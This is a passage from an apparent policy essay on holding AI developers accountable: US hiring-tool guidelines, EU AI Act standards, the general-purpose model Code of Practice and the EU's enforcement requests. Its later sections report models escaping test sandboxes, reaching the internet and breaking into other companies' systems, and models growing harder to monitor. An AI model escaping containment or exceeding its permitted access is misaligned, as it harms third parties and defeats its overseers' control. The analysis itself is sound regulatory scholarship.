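The agencies anticipated this. Under their guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. The EEOC's 2023 guidance calls the rule a "rule of thumb" and notes that courts often prefer tests of statistical significance. So even this precise criterion mainly helps officials decide where to look, and much of the verdict still depends on judgement.

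Just Security argues that the 1978 guidelines suited paper-and-pencil tests and that nobody has written an equivalent for AI hiring tools. The 2023 guidance partly filled this gap by showing employers how to measure disparities in an algorithm's results and warning that they could be liable for a tool that a supplier had designed. But it had no legal force and did not cover how to show that an algorithm measures something relevant to the job. This is probably harder to show for a system that rates facial expressions in a video interview than for a spelling test.

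In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race. It cited New Haven, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because White candidates had done better. The city feared liability if it kept the results, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that discarding them was discrimination. Employers in that position face something close to Rex's contradictory rules.

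The Office of Legal Counsel also objected to how much the guidelines require of employers. It counted 34 essential requirements for documenting just one type of study, and quoted a law professor who finds such demands "incomprehensible" to the typical employer. Too much detail can make a rule as hard to follow as too little. The office's own criterion is far simpler, but almost any hiring algorithm could meet it, because a test need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose.

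The federal personnel office removed the Uniform Guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July 2026, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has submitted a proposal to withdraw them for White House review. The National Law Review reports that a final rule is projected for November 2026 and would take effect in January 2027. But Constangy's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for disparities. They would then be answerable for the results of their hiring tools without the measure they had used for almost fifty years. Conflicting court verdicts on similar tools would be better evidence for the arbitrariness claim than anything in the Dutch or Canadian cases.

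### How much an authority can do with an open duty

A duty can be clear in many cases even if it is vague in others. A developer that released a powerful model without running any tests would breach a duty to assess risks, however that duty was interpreted. American courts therefore don't let a company escape liability by arguing that a law is unclear in other cases when it plainly covers what the company did.

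Courts can also work through the harder cases one at a time, as they have long done with the duty to take reasonable care in negligence law. Companies learn more about what the duty requires from each published decision. This works best with a steady supply of similar cases, but there are few leading AI developers, they can settle disputes privately, and a model may be obsolete by the time a court rules on it. The first developer to lose would also pay for breaking a criterion that nobody had stated. A regulator could avoid this unfairness by explaining its reading of the duty in the first case and saving fines for later ones.

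Precise criteria have a different weakness, because companies can design their products around them. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and fully controlled the exhaust only during the test. The cars met the numerical limit in the laboratory but exceeded it on the road. American regulators could still act because a separate, broader rule banned devices that defeat emission controls. A precise minimum combined with an open-ended duty would be harder to evade than either alone.

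Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so a court needs no rule of conduct. It would still need criteria for deciding what counts as harm and who caused it.

After these replies, the arbitrariness claim is strongest when an authority wants to punish a developer over a point on which informed people could reasonably disagree. An order to delay a release is easier to justify because the developer learns what it must do before it faces a penalty for disobeying, although the delay may cost millions. An authority needs hardly any criterion to ask questions. California's attorney general can ask OpenAI how its models reached the internet without first settling what adequate containment means, and the answers could help the state write a clearer rule.

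## European technical standards and the legal duties they give content to

The European Union's AI Act puts general duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems and relies on private standards bodies to work out the technical details. A provider that follows these standards can more easily prove it has obeyed the law. The first of them gained legal effect only in October 2026, after legislators had postponed the duties.

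The EU has regulated products in this way since 1985. A law on toys, for example, sets only "essential requirements", and European standards supply the rest. The European Commission described this "New Approach" in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. According to *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, however, nobody had used such standards before the AI Act to show that a product respects fundamental rights. Testing whether a toy sheds small parts is easier than testing whether recruitment software treats applicants fairly. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that this might look like a new challenge, and said it had stressed to the standards bodies that they needed experts on fundamental rights.

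### The accuracy requirement, from law to fine

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists software for sorting job applications among the high-risk uses of AI. Article 15 of the Act requires such software to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", and the company that sells it, as the provider, is responsible for meeting that requirement.

The word "appropriate" leaves a lot open, including how to measure accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable.

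| Program | Suitable applicants it puts forward | Unsuitable applicants it puts forward | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Sorts the applicants | 80 of 100 | 120 of 900 | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

The AI Act requires providers to state their accuracy measures in the instructions, but it does not specify which measures to use. The choice matters because a useless program can score higher than a useful one on the simplest measure.

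To settle such details, the Commission sends a formal request to a European standards body. It sent one for AI in May 2023, before the Act passed, and replaced it in 2025. Both requests went to CEN and CENELEC, private organisations that bring together Europe's national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, had existed since June 2021.

The national bodies appoint experts, who draft each standard in working groups and try to reach a consensus. Anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, and the members of CEN and CENELEC normally hold a final vote. Seven Commission officials are observers on the committee. They explain the law and point out where a draft departs from it, but they do not vote or write the text.

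The Commission then decides whether to accept the finished standard. It uses a checklist to check whether the text is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether other people could repeat the tests and objectively verify the results. A standard that passed this review would give Article 15 a concrete criterion, at least for how to measure accuracy.

If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard with legal effect. Software that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means it counts as meeting the part of Article 15 that the standard covers unless an authority shows otherwise. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show that the method satisfies the law.

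A JTC 21 standard covering recruitment software, exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery will probably set out how providers should choose an accuracy measure, test the system and report the result. It is unlikely to set a single accuracy figure for all three. A recruitment software provider would therefore still decide how many good applicants its software may wrongly reject. If the provider followed the standard's procedure, the presumption of conformity would make that decision harder to challenge.

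Before selling the software, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets all the requirements. For recruitment software, the provider does this itself. The provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can choose to do the same if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications, but must bring in an outside body if none exist.

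The provider then takes responsibility for compliance by signing a declaration of conformity. It must keep the declaration for ten years, put the CE mark on the product and enter the system in an EU database. If the software later proves inaccurate, the authorities know which company to ask, even if a supplier or a single engineer caused the fault.

After the sale, a national market surveillance authority can demand the provider's test records and order the provider to correct or withdraw the software. The authority can also act against a system that complies with the Act but endangers people. Arguing that a product followed the rules, as Boeing and the FAA did for the 737 MAX, would therefore help a company less.

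Providers that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a recruitment-software company with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000.

The Commission's AI Office generally takes over from the national authority if the provider built the software on its own general-purpose model. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lets the office impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that ignores its orders. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be about €2.7 million a day.

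### Late standards and postponed duties

A company is thus responsible for meeting the accuracy requirement, an authority can investigate, and there is a consequence for failing, but the criterion for judging compliance was late. CEN and CENELEC missed their August 2025 deadline. The Commission already knew that the drafts had problems, because about a dozen officials had reviewed all of them in February 2025 and found faults in their level of technical detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together.

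The Commission also decided against relying on ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard from 2023 for managing AI systems, because it concluded that the standard differed from the Act in its basic concept of risk and its overall purpose. International management standards mostly treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company could, for example, protect its own objectives by insuring against lawsuits from rejected applicants without making its software fairer.

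In autumn 2025 the Technical Board of CEN and CENELEC adopted two decisions to help JTC 21 deliver its standards, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. That autumn CEN and CENELEC also agreed that they could publish AI standards straight after a successful enquiry, without the usual final vote. Skipping the vote saves time but removes a chance to stop a poor draft.

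The duties for recruitment software were due to start on 2 August 2026. On 8 July, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, moved the dates by adopting Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| AI for listed uses, such as recruitment, exam scoring and credit decisions | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
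| AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators' two main reasons were that the standards and other guidance were late, and that the national authorities that would enforce the duties were late too. Finishing the standards on time would therefore not have been enough to make the Act work everywhere in August 2026.

The delay will last beyond the new dates for some products. If a high-risk system is already on sale when the duties begin, its provider can keep selling it without complying until the system's design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to release systems before December 2027. Recruitment software that changes often may soon lose the exemption, and providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

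### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write missing criteria itself, as "common specifications", if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver standards that neglect fundamental rights. It can do so only if it has not already published a reference to a suitable standard and does not expect to publish one within a reasonable time. Common specifications create the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards.

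In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and said that it could issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Guidance is easier to produce, but a provider that follows it does not gain the presumption of conformity. Common specifications would also have had clearer political accountability, since the Commission answers to Parliament and representatives of the member states would have voted on the text. But the Commission would have needed enough technical knowledge to write them, and Mueller and Yoo's main worry about regulators is that they may lack it. The Commission would also have had to withdraw the specifications once equivalent standards were ready.

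The conditions in Article 41 make the fallback a weak threat. As long as JTC 21 can credibly say that a standard is nearly finished, the Commission will find it hard to argue that it has to step in.

### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026 on 12 July 2026. It took effect on 14 October, after the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced this on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported.

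The standard sets requirements for a quality management system, meaning the policies, procedures and records a company uses to control its own work. It applies to every sector and is mainly for providers of high-risk systems, according to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*. The draft gives content to Article 17 of the Act, as adamleonsmith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. That article requires written procedures for tasks such as testing systems, managing data and reporting serious incidents. It also requires each provider to set out the responsibilities of its managers and staff, which should make it easier to find out who failed to act on a warning.

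The European consumer organisation ANEC helped write the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents ANEC's contribution and describes the result as practical processes that others can verify.

If the recruitment-software company follows EN 18286, it will have a procedure for testing accuracy, a record of the results and someone in charge of the work. An inspector can check all of this. But the company could carry out its procedure faithfully and still sell inaccurate software.

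CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as part of a broader suite. When EN 18286 took effect, no other standard yet created a presumption of conformity under the Act, so providers had no harmonised standard for a system's accuracy, training data, human oversight or cybersecurity.

It is also unclear how much legal protection EN 18286 gives. In its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements for the system, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The Commission has nevertheless accepted that a standard could create the presumption for Article 17, for instance when it assessed ISO/IEC 42001. A provider that relies on EN 18286 will at least have good evidence that it took the duty seriously.

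### Whether legal duties have to wait for criteria

The postponement gives the arbitrariness claim some support. Legislators could have let the open duties take effect and left authorities to interpret them case by case. They decided this would cost companies too much, and wanted standards and guidance in place first to reduce the risk that countries would interpret the duties differently.

But the same amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can cover a general image generator if it could foreseeably produce such images and its provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" safety measures. The amendment lists examples of these measures, such as filters and training the model to refuse, and ties adequacy to the state of the art. Providers had less than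 five months to prepare and no harmonised standard to follow.

So legislators are willing to impose an open duty when they consider the harm urgent. Waiting for standards is easier to defend for the high-risk duties than for the ban, because the high-risk duties cover many useful products and Kaplow's analysis supports detailed rules when they govern many decisions.

Under the Commission's original proposal, from November 2025, the duties would have started a set time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, and no later than the dates in the table. This would have given companies that help write the standards a reason to slow the work down, although the Commission did not suggest in its account of the delay that any company had done so. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Unless they postpone again, recruitment software will have to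 be appropriately accurate from December 2027, even if JTC 21 has not finished the standard that explains how to show this accuracy.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that the technology industry has too much influence over JTC 21. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) accuses companies of writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. According to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the group looked at 143 committee members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% came from civil society.

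The Commission cites a more balanced result from a questionnaire that a task group within JTC 21 sent to the committee's experts in March 2025. The answers indicated that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the committee's experts. The counts may differ because a self-employed consultant could describe himself as independent while Corporate Europe Observatory counts him among the corporate interests.

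Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. The questionnaire results are on an internal platform, and the membership information there shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them or, for consultants, who their clients are.

A large industry presence isn't a fault in itself. The Commission argues that the work needs technical experts and that companies are the main users of the standards. Manufacturers also helped write the American boiler code, which was successful. The greater danger is that industry experts outlast other participants, because drafting takes years and participation is expensive.

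The EU tries to offset this by funding groups that represent other interests. Each year it gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million and the trade union confederation €366,000 for their work on all standards, not only those for AI. These groups have some influence. An association of small businesses chairs the working group responsible for EN 18286, and ANEC has experts in all the working groups. But the environmental organisation on the committee seems mostly to follow the work without joining the technical discussions.

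### Access to the texts and the two court rulings

The EU's Court of Justice has twice ruled on the legal status of harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) concerned a Dublin building whose floors and ceilings cracked because the stone beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The builder sued the supplier under a contract that referred to a harmonised standard, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret that standard. The court held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it. The court also referred to the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies' work.

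In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for four standards, most of them about toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell the texts. The court ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure, because people must be able to find out what the law is.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose a harmonised standard once it has published the standard's reference, so anyone can now ask it for EN 18286. It does not accept that the ruling covers drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, which have no legal effect. The German standards body DIN (2026) sold the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 during the enquiry that ended on 20 April 2026. ETUC notes that all unfinished standards projects are subject to confidentiality requirements. The public therefore has a weaker right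 to read a standard during drafting, when it has a better chance of changing it.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the minutes of the working group drafting EN 18286 and the affiliations of its experts. The Commission answered that it did not hold them. In July Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who opened an inquiry in September. The organisation wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including publication of the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes.

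The Commission replied that members of its expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Applying this rule to JTC 21 would exclude the companies that build AI systems and know most about them. That is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but a provider's employee can disclose who employs her and still sit on a committee. The Commission said only that someone would have to assess how disclosure would affect the business model of CEN and CENELEC.

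In a letter of 30 April 2026, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the court had required access to finished standards but had not decided whether the public could also see agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

In her decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it meaningfully reviews their standards before approving them (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). But she encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested how. She publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency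 around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Her finding is reasonable for the finished standards. The Commission can refuse to publish a standard's reference, and Parliament or a member state can formally object to the standard after publication. The experts who write the standards are much harder to hold to account, because the public cannot find out whom they work for or what they argued.

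The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow her suggestions, and the Commission considers the internal organisation of CEN and CENELEC a matter for them. But the Commission already requires them to report every six months on how they involve small companies and civil society, and it could probably also require a public list of experts and their employers. The Digital Omnibus obliges the Commission to send the standards bodies another request "without undue delay", for standards that help providers comply with the AI Act and other product laws together. The Commission could include the requirement for a public list in that request.

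## The European rules for general-purpose models and their first enforcement test

The standards JTC 21 is drafting suit AI systems with a known purpose, such as sorting job applications. A general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, has more uses than its developer can list in advance. The AI Act therefore gives the developers of these models separate duties, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them.

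Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under Article 55, the developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives cyberattacks, biological incidents and loss of control over a model as examples of systemic risk.

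The Act presumes that a model belongs in the most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Only a handful of models had passed that threshold when legislators adopted it, but hundreds may do so within a few years. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on systemic risk, with a statement by the experts who led the drafting. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. A higher threshold would keep the Commission's attention on the leading developers, but the models it no longer covered would be as dangerous as before.

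### What the Code requires

The Commission published the final Code in July 2025, after nine months of drafting. Independent experts wrote it, with several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other specialists. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover all general-purpose models, and its safety and security chapter covers the most capable ones.

The safety chapter builds on the safety frameworks that leading developers already publish. Each signatory must define tiers of systemic risk, justify its criteria for acceptable risk and describe the safeguards that each tier requires. It must run light tests at set points during development and complete at least one full risk assessment before release. It must normally give the AI Office a full report by the time the model goes on the market, redacting only what national security law requires.

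The developer still decides how much risk is acceptable, which is Singhal's objection to safety frameworks. But an authority now receives the developer's reasons, and a signatory has less freedom to weaken its framework than Anthropic had when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The signatory must explain every update in a changelog and keep the framework at least "state-of-the-art". The second requirement is weak, because the state of the art could decline if all the leading developers relaxed their frameworks together.

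The Code's rules on serious incidents are much more precise. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

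The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI's staff linked its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July 2026, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them before going public, according to a news report on Euronext. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so it seems to have told the Commission in time, although a briefing may not contain everything the Code requires in a report.

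But one of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. The Code requires signatories to look for incidents, for example by reviewing police and media reports, but the five-day reporting period starts only when they find one. A developer that is slow to follow up its own alerts can therefore report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

### What a signature changes

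Article 55 binds a developer whether or not it signs the Code. A developer that signs may rely on the Code as evidence that it complies, and the Commission confirmed in August 2025 that the Code meets the requirements of Article 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*.

The Code does not, however, create a presumption of conformity, which the Act reserves for harmonised standards. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the Code "cannot discharge a duty", and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) also advised that signatories gain no such presumption. The Code's own objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, state that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

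Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer's tests for biological risk were too weak. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the office would have to show that the developer had still broken the law. A developer that followed the Code can point to each measure it took, but the office does not have to presume that those measures were enough.

Signing still has practical advantages. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, Muller and Teilhard De Chardin expect that signatories may face fewer audits, less friction with regulators and easier requests for information. These advantages matter most to a company that expects the AI Office to be active.

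A developer that does not sign the Code must show that it complies through "alternative adequate means", in the words of a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that such a developer compare its own measures with those in the Code. The Code is therefore likely to influence how the AI Office judges even companies that rejected it.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. In July 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced that month that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

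The Commission can also give a code "general validity within the Union" under Article 56, as published on the Future of Life Institute's site. The Commission's 2025 opinion left the Code voluntary.

### Commitment 8 and the missed test

The signatories are companies, and a company's failures usually involve many people. Commitment 8 of the safety chapter therefore requires each signatory to divide responsibility for systemic risk into four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must describe this division in its safety framework.

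An imaginary developer promises in its framework to test a model's hacking ability each time the computing power used to train it doubles. The model reaches one of these points, but an engineering manager postpones the test to keep training on schedule, and nobody ever runs it. The table shows who would have to explain what.

| Role | Typical holder | What the holder would have to explain |
|---|---|---|
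| Ownership | The head of research, with managers below | Why the manager postponed the test, and why the head of research let the training continue |
| Support and monitoring | A chief risk officer | Why nobody noticed the missing test or raised the alarm |
| Assurance | The head of internal audit | Whether anyone had checked that the testing procedure worked before telling the board that it did |
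| Oversight | The board's risk committee | What evidence the committee had asked for, and what it did once it learned of the failure |

The head of research would be held accountable first, because managing the risk was part of that job. The chief risk officer could not avoid responsibility by pointing out that someone else had skipped the test, because the officer's job was to notice such failures. This is one of Bovens's solutions to the problem of many hands.

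The Code treats a company's division of roles as adequate if it follows a set pattern suited to the company's risks. Under this pattern, the executive in charge of support and monitoring must not also run research or product development. At Boeing's airliner division, by contrast, the vice president responsible for safety and compliance also led the work the FAA had delegated. Separating the roles reduces that kind of conflict but doesn't remove it, because the head of research and the chief risk officer may both report to a chief executive who wants an early release.

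Commitment 8 requires management to ensure that the people responsible for risk have enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. It also requires a "healthy risk culture". Signs of this may include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and the absence of retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. Survey results are easier to check than culture itself, but a company can make them look good by choosing its own questions.

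On 28 October 2026 the EU Publications Office published the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. The report concentrates on the division into four roles, which it finds most in need of clarification. It starts from the ordinary meaning of the text, then considers related law and the purpose of the measure. It also compares the Code with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities for developers and a detailed checklist for the four roles.

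The checklist could make enforcement less arbitrary because a developer and an inspector can work through the same items. But it appeared more than 15 months after the Code and almost three months after the Commission gained the power to impose fines. It also cannot show whether people will act on their responsibilities. OpenAI signed the Code in 2025 but still had to promise clearer internal responsibilities after the Hugging Face break-in.

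The people in the table answer mainly to one another and to the board. If the AI Office found a breach of the Act, it would fine the company. Investigators would still learn from the framework whose decisions to ask about, which outsiders usually cannot work out for themselves.

### The Commission's powers

The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market were given two more years to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, the Commission can now request information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have the developer withdraw it.

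The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so it sets the limit for the largest developers. The €15 million limit can be severe for smaller developers. One with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it.

Developers can be fined solely for refusing to answer an information request, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They therefore have a duty to answer, which makes the AI Office a forum in Bovens's sense.

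The European Commission's online FAQ entry *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first choice. In these talks, the office assesses a developer's practices and clarifies what the law requires, and it may use its formal powers if the talks are not enough. This approach suits a new law with open-ended duties, but outsiders cannot tell whether a quiet dialogue means that the developer is complying or that the office is being lenient.

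The office also has several ways to learn about breaches. Employees of AI developers can report them through a secure whistleblower channel, which the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended a year earlier. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the office to systemic risks. The European Commission convened a special meeting of the panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

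The office still depends heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament, and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about matters such as test results and computing power. Building this capacity is probably a better use of money than collecting more reports, because a model report helps little if nobody at the office can repeat its tests. The experts who led the drafting wanted 100 people in the office's AI safety unit and recommended much higher pay and faster recruitment to attract them.

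### The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission made its first formal move in August, within weeks of gaining its powers. It sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission did not name the companies. Some of the questions concerned copyright.

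In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests (Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026)). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient. Virkkunen said the first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models (Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026)). The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

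According to Uuk's summary of a report by the news site Rapporteur, the Commission later asked the two companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The question about the number of incidents was sensible because Anthropic's first search had missed one.

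On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc relates that these could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings or fined either company.

### Whether the research exemption covers the incidents

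The Commission may find it difficult to go further, because the models escaped during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such cases. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service.

The companies can argue that they are exempt because they were testing how well their models could hack, and testing is one of the activities the article names. Some of the lawyers Constantin cites conclude that the Act does not cover the incidents. An exemption also makes sense because a developer that risked a fine whenever a test went wrong might run fewer tests, and would then know less about what its models can do.

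One reply is that the exemption ends when a model goes on the market. A developer that tests a model already on sale could hardly claim that the test came before release. The developer might argue that a version without the usual safeguards is a different model, which it never released. That argument would be awkward if it had run the test to find out how dangerous the released model was.

Article 55 also counts against a broad exemption because it requires developers to mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. The reference to development would have little effect if the Act ignored everything that happened before release. The Code supports this reading, since its signatories recognise that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. But as DLA Piper noted, the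 Code was not intended to create new obligations, so a court could still read the Act more narrowly.

Other lawyers and researchers focus on models that a company uses internally. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys an AI system internally, or once people in the EU use its output. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume that in-house models are outside the Act. This reasoning works well for an unreleased model that a developer's staff use to write code every day, but less well for one that is only being tested for hacking ability, because the company is still studying it.

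Article 2(8) also excludes testing "in real-world conditions" from the exemption. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation. OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their tests closed, so the exclusion fits the incidents poorly, even though the models attacked real organisations.

The Commission could avoid part of the problem by investigating the companies' preparations instead of the tests. Stanciuc cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then ask whether each company had foreseen that a model might escape and had taken reasonable precautions. Anthropic's failure to check the internet connections would matter more here than the escape of OpenAI's model from an environment the company had tested. The Commission would still need to show that the duty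 to assess risks applied during internal research, and its case would probably be stronger for models already on the market than for unreleased ones.

The Act's separate duty to report incidents to the Commission may not cover every escape. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that future incidents may not be reportable. This matters because more developers are finding such cases. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had guessed login details and entered three companies' systems during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

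Another difficulty is that the incidents took place before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines, although the duties already applied. OpenAI and Anthropic might argue that a fine would punish them retroactively. The Commission could answer that they knew their duties in advance, or limit its case to what they did after 2 August, such as how fully they answered its questions and whether they corrected their procedures.

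The consequence is the most doubtful of the four links. The companies' own rules required closed test environments, the Act makes each developer responsible for its models, and the AI Office has obtained answers about what happened. But if the exemption covers the tests, the office cannot fine a developer for letting a model escape from one. The exemption could also make it harder for the office to find out about later incidents, because a developer might refuse to answer questions about work it considers outside the Act. Virkkunen told European news agencies that a company which calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. But a model can break into another company's systems without going on sale, and keeping it off the market would strengthen the developer's claim to the exemption.

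## American state laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

California can fine the largest AI developers for failing to follow their own safety frameworks. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect at the start of 2026, requires them to publish a framework and follow it. The framework is therefore the standard that California holds each developer to. The European Code of Practice builds on the same frameworks, but the AI Office ultimately judges developers against the AI Act.

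New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. All three can take effect without waiting for anyone to write a technical standard, which is what delayed the European duties for high-risk systems. The drawback is that the state enforces whatever the developer chose to promise.

### What SB 53 requires

The statute, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The count includes operations used in later fine-tuning. A company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". It is a large one if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

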